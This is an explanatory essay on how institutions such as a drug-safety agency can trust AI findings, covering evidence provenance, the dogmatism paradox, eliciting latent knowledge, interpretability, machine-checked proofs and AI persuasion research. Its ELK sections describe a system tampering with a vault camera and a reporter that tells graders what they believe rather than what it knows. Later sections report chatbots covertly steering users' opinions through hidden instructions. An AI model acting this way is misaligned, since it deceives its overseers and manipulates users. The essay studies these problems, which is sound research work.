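4. Anyone who receives the file can check the signature and recompute the hash. A mismatch shows that the content has changed since the signing.
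5. A program that edits the file can add a new signed record that refers to the earlier one.

If the check succeeds, the recipient knows whose key signed the file and that the content has not changed since. The content can still be false or misleading because, as He and Yu note, signatures authenticate data and the possession of a key, not the facts. Somebody can point a signing camera at a screen showing a fake, and the camera will sign the picture. A hospital can sign a genuine scan that a nurse has filed under the wrong patient's name. A missing record also proves little, because many honest people don't use the technology and a screenshot doesn't keep the record.

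Signatures still make it much harder to impersonate a hospital. If a hospital's key is stolen, they also help the agency find every file signed with it. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Event Recap*, Elizabeth Seger of Demos and Andy Dudfield of the fact-checking organization Full Fact both recommended provenance technology to rebuild trust in authoritative voices. It can do this only for voices that deserve trust, because careless agencies can sign their announcements too.

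### The dogmatism paradox

All these measures help an agency hold on to well-founded conclusions, but a belief with too much protection can become impossible to change. In a 1972 lecture, the philosopher Saul Kripke presented an apparently sound argument for protecting beliefs in exactly this way. *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* (2016) quotes his steps. For an agency that knows the drug injures the liver, they are:

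1. If someone knows one thing, knows that it entails another, and infers the second on that basis, she knows the second thing too.
2. If the drug injures the liver, any evidence that it does not is misleading, because it leads to a false conclusion.
3. The agency knows that the drug injures the liver, and it knows step 2.
4. The agency therefore knows that any evidence against its belief is misleading.
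5. If someone knows that a type of action leads to a result she wants above all to avoid, she should resolve now not to take it. Here the action is doubting or denying the danger because of future evidence, and the result is losing a true belief or gaining a false one.
6. The agency should therefore resolve not to let any evidence against its belief influence it.

Every step looks reasonable, but an agency that followed the advice would ignore even a large and careful trial.

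Gilbert Harman replied that new evidence can change what a person knows. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, you know that your car is in the parking lot, so you know that any report to the contrary would be misleading. Then a reliable colleague tells you that he saw a car just like yours being towed away. You no longer know where your car is, so you no longer know that his report is misleading, and you can't dismiss it. *The Toxin and the Dogmatist* (Beddor, 2019) gives a numerical example. Suppose knowledge requires 95 percent confidence and you are 96 percent confident. You would lose your knowledge if you got evidence that was only 1.3 times as likely if you are wrong as if you are right.

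But Kripke's argument is about a resolution made in advance. Harman explains why the agency can't ignore the trial after reading it. He does not explain why the agency, while it still knows that the drug is dangerous, shouldn't plan to ignore the trial or arrange never to see it.

Beddor answers with a puzzle about a billionaire who offers you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a mild poison the next afternoon. You know that by the afternoon you will already have the money or have missed it, and so will have no reason to drink. You therefore can't rationally intend to drink. Beddor concludes that it is irrational to intend to do something you know will be irrational when you do it, such as ignoring strong evidence.

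Avoiding evidence altogether is also a mistake if it is free to gather. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that gathering free evidence maximizes expected value. Suppose the agency has 10,000 conclusions, each 96 percent likely to be true, and can check each with a free test that is right 99 percent of the time. The test will wrongly contradict about 96 of the 9,600 true conclusions but expose about 396 of the 400 false ones, so avoiding it would protect the 96 true conclusions at the expense of leaving 396 errors undetected.

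This answer assumes that most of what we know has some chance of being false. *Fallibility and Dogmatism* (Salow, 2024) argues that the assumption is unnecessary. The agency has a reason to avoid a study only if it thinks the study might contain strong evidence against its belief. On a standard theory of how beliefs should change, nobody can rationally hold a belief while thinking this, because a discovery that is consistent with everything you believe never forces you to give any of it up. If that theory is wrong, the agency should consider the possibility that the study would change its mind. In that case the study would contain strong evidence against the belief, and the agency could no longer assume that avoiding it would preserve a true belief.

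*Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* instead accepts Kripke's conclusion for someone who cares above all about keeping true beliefs and avoiding false ones. But it distinguishes what a person should do given all the facts from what she should do given what she can tell. For example, a dying woman with a miraculous cure in front of her should drink it given the facts, even if she has no idea what it is. The paper extends its defense to people who know that they know something. This defense is a poor basis for an institution's policy, though, because an agency that is wrong about the drug can be just as convinced that it knows as one that is right. A rule of ignoring evidence against what it knows would therefore protect its errors too. The belief the rule protected would also not be knowledge, because the agency would hold it whether or not the drug was harmful.

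### Keeping beliefs open to change

Sometimes it is reasonable to ignore evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an auditor who has good grounds to expect a biased list of facts, and so ignores the list when it arrives. He has reason to distrust the list itself, not merely the conclusion it supports. Similarly, an agency can disregard reports from an account it has caught committing forgery, but it shouldn't disregard a report just because it disagrees with what the report says.

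A skilled manipulator can make this difference hard to see. If a manufacturer persuades the assessors that a rival pays all its critics, each new criticism will seem to confirm the warning. Harman's reply doesn't help here, because the assessors discount the evidence before it can lower their confidence. The philosopher Endre Begby calls this kind of warning evidential preemption. It can also be good advice, as when a bank tells customers to ignore anyone who asks for their password. The agency can guard against manipulative warnings by insisting on reasons for distrust that it can check without first assuming that the critics are wrong about the drug.

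Another difficulty is that Harman's reply covers only evidence strong enough to destroy knowledge, not weaker evidence. The physicist Robert Millikan measured the elementary electric charge and won a Nobel Prize in 1923. When Gerald Holton went through Millikan's notebooks in 1978, he was shocked by how much contrary data Millikan had left out. Scientists have to discard some bad measurements, but each omission makes the remaining data look more consistent and the next omission easier to justify.

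The agency could make this mistake with a series of small studies. Suppose it is 99 percent sure that the drug is harmful, and ten independent studies arrive one at a time, each with a result 1.3 times as likely if the drug is harmless as if it is harmful. The first lowers the agency's confidence only to 98.7 percent, so it may seem negligible. If the agency dismisses each study as negligible, it will still be 99 percent sure after the tenth, when it should be 88 percent sure.

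The agency should therefore protect its ability to change its mind rather than any particular conclusion. It could easily lock the database entry that lists the drug as harmful, but this would prevent honest trials from correcting the entry as well as forgers from tampering with it. It would do better to protect the record of why it reached that conclusion, including what evidence it discounted and why. The people responsible for the warning should not be able to stop doctors, patients and critics from submitting evidence, and someone else needs the authority to reopen the case. Forgers will submit evidence too. The agency can limit the damage by adjusting its confidence as evidence arrives, but checking where the evidence came from before it issues or withdraws a warning.

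## Knowledge representability: putting what an AI knows into human terms

Knowledge representability means that what an AI system knows can be expressed in a form its intended users can understand, check and act on. An agency can trace the evidence behind a conclusion only if it can say what the conclusion is, which is hard when an AI system has found a pattern in ten thousand reports that fits no existing diagnosis. The term has no settled technical meaning and is easy to confuse with knowledge representation, an old branch of AI research that encodes what people know so that computers can use it.

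### Stating, checking and understanding

A system's knowledge can reach people at three levels. They can state a finding if they have a sentence, formula or list that expresses it. They can check it if they have a way to test it without relying on the system's claim that it is true. They understand it if they can explain why it holds, tell when it would stop holding, and apply it to new cases.

A finding must be stated before people can check or understand it, but they can do either without the other. Suppose the drug-safety agency's system reports that the drug injures patients who score above 4 on a formula with 200 blood measurements. The assessors can state this finding and check it by calculating the score for new patients and waiting to see who falls ill. But they do not understand it, and couldn't say, for instance, whether a chemically similar drug would harm the same people. They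 might also understand the claim that the drug killed a particular patient thirty years ago, but be unable to check it because nobody kept her blood samples.

The answer also depends on who the users are and how much time they have. A toxicologist with a month may be able to check a finding that an assessor with two days cannot. Beisbart discusses AI's contribution to knowledge separately from its contribution to understanding. For example, biologists may be justified in believing AlphaFold 2's predictions without understanding any better how proteins fold.

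### A report as a map

To put something into words, a system has to map its own distinctions onto ones its audience makes. This loses much of the detail, usually without harm. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical system that keeps track of a diamond by recording what is at every point in space. Its owners think in terms of a few places, such as inside the vault, inside a robber's pack or out of the country. The system can find the diamond's coordinates, look up which of these places they fall in, and tell the owners everything they wanted to know.

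The map causes trouble when it merges things the audience needs to tell apart. Suppose the drug's 80,000 patients fall into eight equally large groups according to whether they are over 65, whether they drink heavily, and whether they have a certain pattern across dozens of blood measurements. The AI system recognizes all three features. The agency has words for age and drinking but none for the blood pattern, so it has only four categories. Picking out one of eight equally likely groups takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information, and the agency's categories supply log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

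Now suppose the drug injures 2 percent of the 10,000 heavy drinkers over 65 who have the blood pattern, or 200 people, and nobody else. In the agency's vocabulary, the most specific thing the system can honestly report is that the drug injures 1 percent of heavy drinkers over 65, because that category also includes 10,000 people who are in no danger. If the agency restricts a drug only when the risk to a category exceeds 1.5 percent, it will do nothing, and 200 people will be injured. If its limit is 0.5 percent, it will take a useful medicine away from 10,000 people it would never have hurt.

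The agency can express a yes-or-no fact about the groups only if the answer is the same for every group that shares a label. A drug could harm any of 2⁸ = 256 combinations of the eight groups, counting none and all, but the agency can express only 2⁴ = 16 of them. None of those 16 is a single group, so if a drug harms only one group, no honest report in the agency's vocabulary can identify exactly which patients are at risk.

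A longer report would not help by itself. Two labels in a row could encode sixteen different things, more than enough for eight groups. But the assessors would have to know what each code stood for, and they have no concept of the blood pattern. The system could truthfully report that the danger is confined to half of a category, but it could not identify which half in words the assessors know.

The agency can still get the missing bit by extending its vocabulary. The system could give it a list of the affected patients, but that would protect only those patients. A formula for calculating the blood pattern would cover new patients too. Researchers could also use it to compare the two halves of the category, and perhaps discover what the pattern does in the body and give it a name.

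It is uncertain how often AI systems will know things that people have no words for, but *Large Knowledge Models* gives a reason to expect it. The essay argues that the long lists of numbers AI systems use internally are "strictly more expressive than text", and that combining and restating knowledge as text degrades its meaning. The limit is what readers can take in, since the numbers could be printed as text but nobody could understand them. The essay proposes storing knowledge in the numerical format, as separate entries labeled with their sources. An assessor could then see which reports an entry came from, even if she could not read the entry itself.

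### Eliciting latent knowledge

Even when the right words exist, a system might not use them to report what it knows. Christiano, Cotra and Xu, then at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, called the problem of getting it to do so "eliciting latent knowledge". Their example is an AI-controlled vault that protects a diamond:

1. A predictor learns to forecast what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions.
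2. The system searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people.
3. Some of these actions are too complicated for people to follow. One might let a thief take the diamond but leave the camera showing a picture of it.
4. To predict that picture correctly, the predictor must in some sense have worked out that somebody will tamper with the camera.

The owners want to ask whether the diamond is really there. They could add a second component, a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions. They would train it on simple cases in which people are confident of the answer and hope that it also answers honestly in hard cases.

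At least two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. The direct translator puts what the predictor has inferred into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after seeing the video and gives that as its answer. In the drug-safety agency, the corresponding question might be whether a batch of patient reports is genuine. The system may have detected something in the timing of the reports that the assessors would miss.

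| Batch of reports | Direct translator's answer | Human simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | Genuine | Genuine |
| Clumsy forgery | Forged | Forged |
| Forgery too good for the assessors, which the system has detected | Forged | Genuine |

Training can include only the kinds of batch in the top two rows, because nobody can supply correct labels for the bottom one. Both reporters give the same answers on the top two rows, so they score the same. If the assessors make mistakes, training will favor the simulator. Suppose the assessors label 1,000 batches and get 30 wrong. A simulator that copies their mistakes scores 100 percent, while an honest reporter that knows the truth about every batch scores 97 percent.

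More sensors would help somewhat. The vault's owners could install cameras that watch each other, just as the agency could telephone hospitals. Christiano and colleagues recommend independent sensors but don't want to rely on them, because a sufficiently capable system might find plans that fool them all. They also think it is dangerous to be in a contest with one's own security system.

The method could reveal only what a system knows. If the agency's system could not tell a forged report from a genuine one, the forgery would fool both the system and an assessor, and no reporter could reveal it.

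### Why good feedback is not enough

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues were optimistic about making significant progress within a year, or at least learning clearly why the problem was hard. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, have since made part of the difficulty precise. They distinguish an honest answer, which matches what the system believes, from a truthful one, which matches the world. Suppose the system has observed o and somebody asks for the value of a variable Y. Then:

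the answer y is honest ⇔ Pr_A(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr_A(Y = ŷ | o) for every possible value ŷ

Here Pr_A is the probability in the system's own model of the world, so the honest answer is the system's best guess. That answer leaves out how confident the system is, which the agency would also want to know. A system that thinks harm is 51 percent likely gives the same honest answer as one that thinks it is 99 percent likely.

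A variable can be latent, or hidden from people, for different reasons. Neptune was hidden from the astronomers who inferred its existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. A drone's owner may receive the same laser measurements as the drone but be unable to interpret them. In either case, people can't base feedback directly on the hidden variable.

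Friedl and colleagues prove that in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable system that is in a position to guess the truth will be honest exactly when it is truthful. Rewarding true answers therefore looks like a way to produce honesty, but two further results show how this can fail. If the people or programs that grade the answers make mistakes that a system can learn to predict, every system that gets the best possible score from them will be dishonest, because it will say what the graders believe. Training may still produce such a system even if the graders make no mistakes during training, as long as they would make some outside it.

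The second result follows because reporting one's beliefs and predicting the grader's verdict lead to the same best behavior throughout training. If the training method does not favor either of two systems that do equally well, it may produce either one. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a system that learns to label computer code as correct or incorrect from an engineer's verdicts, all of which are right. It may learn to recognize correct code, or code that the engineer would approve of. These differ when the code has a fault too subtle for the engineer to spot.

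This proves that good feedback cannot guarantee honesty, but it doesn't show how likely dishonesty is. Real training methods favor some solutions, perhaps simpler ones, over others. Christiano and colleagues found it plausible that the most natural way for a system to answer is to translate its own understanding. They also considered several ways to push training in that direction and found a possible failure in each. An agency that relied on feedback alone would be assuming that training had produced an honest system, without being able to check.

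The Alignment Research Center offered prizes for better ideas. Its *ELK prize results* describes one proposal that uses pairs of situations that look identical on camera, with the diamond safe in one and stolen in the other. A human simulator must give the same answers in both, while a direct translator can give different ones, so training could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter's answers might differ because it detects something else, such as which door the thief used, and still be wrong about the diamond.

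Another approach is to design the system to put what it knows into human terms. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a system that separates factual statements from statements about what people say. "The drug injures the liver" and "an assessor wrote that the drug injures the liver" would have separate probabilities, and users could ask for the first without getting the second. The system would also have to state the hidden factors it relies on, and training would reward those statements only if they improved its predictions. The paper acknowledges that parts of the system that don't use words could still hold beliefs that no statement expresses.

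None of these proposals deals with the eight patient groups. Friedl and colleagues assume that the system and its users divide the world into the same variables, and they ask what it would mean for the system to answer honestly about a variable that matches nothing in its model. The agency has the reverse problem because it cannot ask about a blood pattern it has never thought of. *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the problem as particularly hard when "ontology mismatches" can be arbitrarily severe.

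### Reading a system from the inside

If a system's answers aren't enough to establish what it knows, researchers can try to examine its internal workings. This work aims to improve interpretability, which is how well people can work out what an AI system represents internally and why it gives an answer. A language model contains a very large number of artificial neurons, small units that each take in many numbers and put out one. If each neuron stood for something recognizable, people could read the model's knowledge one neuron at a time.

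For years, understanding a network by studying its individual neurons seemed unlikely to work. Researchers had found neurons that responded to unrelated things, including one in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, called superposition, was that a network with too few neurons for its concepts represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons. Many researchers therefore stopped studying individual neurons and trained a second model to separate the concepts in the first.

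In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that this was largely a mistake. He had helped find some of the original evidence for superposition, but now blames most of the apparent mixing on flaws in older network designs and weak research tools. From preliminary checks of one open language model, he estimates that about 90 percent of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. Another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata points out that part of the difference depends on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself" during training, which counts as one job only if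 these are accepted as related.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) provide further support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which examined both what activates each neuron and what it contributes to the model's output. One neuron responds to a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to a question about the author of a Gospel. It adds the word "John" in both cases, so its output is consistent even though the questions are unrelated. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

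In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of what neurons do. Given a description, another model could tell passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons really mix unrelated things.

Random text makes this test easy to pass, even for a description that leaves out something important. In the example of the eight patient groups, suppose a neuron fires for heavy drinkers over 65 who have the blood pattern, and a researcher describes it as responding to "elderly heavy drinkers". Random passages rarely mention such people, so the description would predict the neuron's behavior almost perfectly. But it would omit the blood pattern, which is the one distinction the agency needs. Somebody would notice the omission only by testing the description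 on elderly heavy drinkers without the pattern. Descriptions of neurons are also written in human vocabulary, so they lose detail just as other reports do.

It is also hard to understand how a model's neurons work together, even for someone who understands each one, and the number involved grows as models improve. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need at each step to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the largest has so many more neurons that it still needs about twenty times as many.

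Another common method is to read directions instead of neurons. A model's internal state at any moment is a list of numbers, or a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and many researchers assume that each concept corresponds to a direction in that space. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) found a direction that pushes a model toward four different tasks depending on how strongly it is applied, and two directions that each produce one task but together produce a third, unrelated one. Hewitt grants that the assumption often works well, but an assessor who relied on it could read a concept correctly at one strength and wrongly at another.

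These studies used models whose inner workings anyone can examine. testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the neuron findings apply to models with undisclosed designs, but expects at least some of the work to carry over.

### What a model can put into words

Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, have looked more directly at which parts of a model's internal state it can report. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, introduces a tool called the Jacobian lens. For any internal state, it estimates which words that state makes the model more likely to say, now or later. The calculation is:

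lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J·h))

h is the list of numbers at some layer of the model. J is a matrix that describes how a small change in h affects the final layer, averaged over a thousand sample texts. W turns the final layer into a score for each word or piece of a word, "norm" rescales the numbers, and "softmax" converts the scores into probabilities. The averaging picks out what the model is generally able to output, not just what it happens to output in one text.

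The lens often reveals things that appear in neither the question nor the answer. For example, when a model read the raw sequence of a protein, the lens displayed the protein's biological function. When the researchers suppressed the part of the internal state that the lens picks out, the model still wrote fluently and drew many simple inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. The researchers conclude that models can report and reason with a small set of representations, but cannot report most of their processing.

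That is encouraging for anyone who wants to know what a model is deliberately working on. But the lens can only display words the model already has, and its basic form can only display those that are a single unit of the model's vocabulary. There is no word for the blood pattern, so it might show up indirectly, as a cluster of related terms, or it might belong to the processing that the lens cannot put into words. In that second case, an empty readout would not mean that the model had missed the pattern.

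Written-out reasoning is useful evidence with a similar limitation. Assessors can read it without special tools and often see which reports the system considered, but a model may reach an answer partly or entirely through steps it never writes down. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says Anthropic's interpretability team is increasingly concerned that models will do more of their reasoning internally as they become more capable. Assessors should look into a suspicious batch of reports if the written reasoning mentions one, but they can't conclude that the system noticed nothing just because it wrote nothing down.

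### Teaching a new concept

All these methods start from words that people already have. Another option is to teach people new concepts, which researchers have done with chess. AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from AlphaZero's internal workings that appear to go beyond human chess knowledge. They then showed positions illustrating each concept to four top grandmasters, who all improved at solving positions of this kind.

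This is the best direct evidence that people can learn knowledge an AI system discovered on its own and nobody had put into words. The grandmasters learned the concepts largely from examples, much as a medical student learns to recognize a rash. The agency could try the same with the blood pattern by showing its assessors pairs of patients who differ in the pattern but not in age or drinking.

But the study tested four of the world's best players on positions chosen to illustrate the concepts. It doesn't show that they could explain what they had learned, or that ordinary players would learn it. Chess is also unusually convenient, since the rules never change and a player can find out whether a move works by playing on. Assessors who thought they had learned to recognize a dangerous blood pattern might wait a year to find out whether they were right. Schut and colleagues also had to select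 concepts that people could learn from, so their success is weak evidence about how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people can't learn.

### Proofs that people can check but may not understand

Mathematics has the clearest cases of knowledge that people can check without understanding. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. The company withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, 2026). About 45 percent of the 722 manuscripts came with code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, a group that promotes computer-checked mathematics (*...and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026).

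Lean is a program that checks mathematical proofs. A mathematician or an AI system writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier results. A proof that depends on a wrong sign would fail. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, how they found it or whether they were honest, so a reader doesn't need to trust the model. This makes a machine-checked proof far more secure than any answer the drug-safety agency gets from its system.

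People still have to compare the formal statement of a theorem with the human one to make sure the computer has checked the theorem they care about. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because that number system has no negatives. The rule that a − b + b always equals a is therefore false for Lean's natural numbers, although it is true of ordinary integers. If a theorem is badly translated, even a perfect proof of it does not establish the result stated in the paper's title. Reading a theorem and its definitions is usually much easier than reading the proof, so checking takes less work than it used to.

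A mathematician who understands a proof knows which idea makes it work, which assumptions she could drop and where else the idea might apply. A successful check in Lean gives her none of this, though it takes much less time than understanding the proof. If one mathematician took two weeks to read each manuscript closely, reading all 722 would take about 28 years. Some of the proofs may turn out to be simple once people have studied them, and AI systems can help by explaining them. Until mathematicians understand the proofs, they can justifiably rely on the checked results but won't be able to say why they are true.

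*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, and the model got the right final answer to 49. Several of its answers were at first marked wrong because of errors in the human solutions. Training a model on those solutions would have rewarded it for repeating the experts' mistakes, which is how training comes to favor a human simulator. Representability was useful here because the experts could follow the disputed calculations closely enough to see that the model was right and correct their own solutions, rather than having to choose between trusting the model and trusting themselves.

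No software can verify claims about the liver the way Lean verifies mathematical proofs. A computer can check that a risk estimate follows from a set of reports and a statistical model, but not that the patients exist or that the model suits them. The agency needs new observations to check the claim that the drug is dangerous for certain people.

The agency can test a finding and act on it even if nobody understands it. Suppose the system divides new patients who are over 65 and drink heavily into two equal groups and marks one as at risk, without explaining the difference. The agency locks the list away before anyone falls ill. Over the next year, 12 of these patients suffer liver damage, and all 12 are in the group marked as at risk. If the division were meaningless, the chance of this would be 1 in 2¹², or 1 in 4,096. The agency would have good reason to believe that the system had found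 something real, and could protect the patients on the list.

But the agency would not know how far to trust the list elsewhere. The blood pattern might reflect how the liver works, or it might come from a testing machine that one group of hospitals uses. If those hospitals also treated sicker patients, the list would have passed the test either way. If the pattern did come from the machine, the list could become useless as soon as a hospital bought a new one. Assessors who understood the pattern would know to ask about the machine, but without that understanding they would not discover the problem until more people had been injured.

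### Human experts are opaque too

One objection is that people already depend on knowledge they can't inspect. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is about to deteriorate without being able to say how she knows. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language summary of the research on what models can report, starts its comparison with the human brain, where most processing is invisible to the person. When experts do explain their reasons, most listeners can't follow them. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* points out that nobody has the time or ability to master every subject, so everyone depends on the testimony of scientists, journalists and other specialists. If that dependence is reasonable, it seems unfair to demand more of an AI system with a better record.

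Much of this is right. Opacity alone is no reason to reject a source, and a process reliabilist would judge both a nurse and a machine by their track records. In some respects, AI systems are easier to examine than nurses. Researchers with access to a system's internal workings can run it a thousand times on slightly different versions of the same patient's case, switch off a few of its artificial neurons, and restore it to an earlier state, none of which they can do with a nurse.

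But institutions check what experts tell them. A doctor's hunch can start an inquiry at the agency, but a warning needs case records, studies and reasons that other specialists can examine. Patients who cannot judge the pharmacology themselves rely on pharmacologists to do so. When the agency asks its AI system for a finding that specialists can check, it is applying the same standard it applies to people. The blood pattern is unusual because no specialist can currently evaluate the system's reasons. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* warns of a future in which human review of AI systems' work becomes obsolete, and argues that trustworthy systems should be falsifiable as well as competent.

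Human experts also have much in common with the people who rely on them. A nurse's hunch probably concerns something other nurses could learn to notice, such as a patient's color or breathing, and her colleagues recognize the kinds of mistakes she makes. An AI system may depend on features that no person would notice, and it may fail in cases that any person would find easy. A good record therefore justifies trusting an AI system in fewer new situations than it would for a person, because it is harder to tell which new situations resemble the old ones.

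Doctors trained in different hospitals make partly different mistakes, so a second doctor's opinion is worth more than a second answer from the same AI system. If most hospitals in a country use one system, a single error could affect patients across the country before any independent source contradicted it. An opaque judgment that thousands of institutions share therefore needs better evidence than one nurse's opinion about one patient.

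The comparison with people therefore supports using AI findings that nobody fully understands, at least where the agency can test them and reverse its decision if they fail. It gives much less support to relying on findings that nobody can check. An agency that received such a finding could still treat it like a hunch from a respected doctor and look for evidence its own specialists can examine.

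## Deliberate attacks on belief and evidence

Specialists who check an AI system's finding rely on their own judgment, published sources, and measurements such as surveys and trials. Someone who wants the drug-safety agency to reach a false conclusion can attack any of these. AI makes all these attacks easier, but the evidence that they work is much stronger for some than for others.

### How persuasive AI is in conversation

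*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models for about nine minutes, and rated it again. The researchers instructed the model to argue for a particular position using one of eight approaches. The persuasive effect is the difference between these participants' final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

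Supplying facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to people's moral values did worse than that basic instruction. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear, added less than half a point.

An attacker does not need a leading company's model to persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues paired a small, freely available model with a second model, which they trained to predict the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies and used to choose each reply. This made the small model about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, so safeguards on the largest commercial models would not stop every attacker.

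Claims tended to be less accurate when the AI was more persuasive. Of 466,769 fact-checked claims, 81 percent were rated accurate. But when one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that about 30 percent of claims would be inaccurate with the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions.

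Telling a model to invent information made it less accurate but no more persuasive, so these results don't show that lies persuade better than truths. The total number of claims predicted persuasiveness, and a model that has to produce many claims quickly may run out of true ones. But the false claims did not noticeably make the model less persuasive, so its audience did little to keep it accurate.

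*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders, who competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues.

| Persuader | Shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
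| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

AI's advantage seems to come from volume. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Participants were also poor at spotting falsehoods. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of that persuader's claims that were false.

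In a separate test, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to charity. Canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and AI by 21 pence, so the effect extends to what people do with small sums of real money.

Most of the effect on opinion fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect of the human persuaders. This is less reassuring if the attacker knows when a decision is due, because the false belief needs to last only until then. For example, an attacker might convince an assessor that a drug is harmless two days before the agency decides.

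### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to discuss the issue. In everyday use, people choose their own subjects, and a company that wanted to influence them would have to work its message into those conversations. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, but a more careful company could make its message harder to notice.

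Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could covertly change people's political views. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 people, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, a randomly chosen group used a version that argued against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the topic fitted naturally into the conversation. Everyone else used the ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

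If the answers had been votes in a referendum, eight weeks of covert argument would have moved support by 1 percentage point and the single open conversation by 21. The 1-point estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero. On a finer scale that combined three questions, the covert arguments moved opinion by a barely detectable 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions vary). The open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much.

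These results are compatible with the earlier experiments, which measured the effect of a persuasive conversation once it happens. Velez and colleagues also let the frequency of such conversations vary, and found that they were rare. Even after the researchers added features that encouraged users to talk about economics, the chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4 percent of the group's conversations, and 40 percent of the group never saw the topic.

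The rarity of the covert arguments explains only part of the tenfold gap. Assignment to the covert group raised the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its side by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on the people who heard it, only a fifth of the open conversation's 0.36. The covert arguments were also much weaker. Sentences mentioning basic income came to about 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Some people also heard the covert arguments weeks before the final survey, while the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately.

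People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings for covert arguments heard 2.4 times as many of them as people whose conversations offered the fewest, but changed their minds no more. In a side experiment, however, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to praise social media. Opinion moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and most of the shift remained three weeks later. Hidden persuasion can work when the conversation is about the subject the persuader cares about.

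An assessor is normally in that situation, because she consults the agency's system about the drug in order to decide about it. Someone who secretly changed the system's instructions would not have to wait for the drug to come up. The assessor has training and original reports that participants in these experiments lacked, and none of them was making a professional decision, so the results may not apply to her. But the agency should not take much comfort from the 1-point result.

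Covert persuasion can also be detected. Users of the altered chatbot were more likely to find it biased and less willing to keep using it. Because the persuasion has to appear in the chatbot's output, Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could look for politicized changes in its answers to the same questions. The agency could run a similar check on its system by regularly giving it old cases with known outcomes, including some about drugs whose manufacturers have the most to gain.

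### Using the same methods to correct false beliefs

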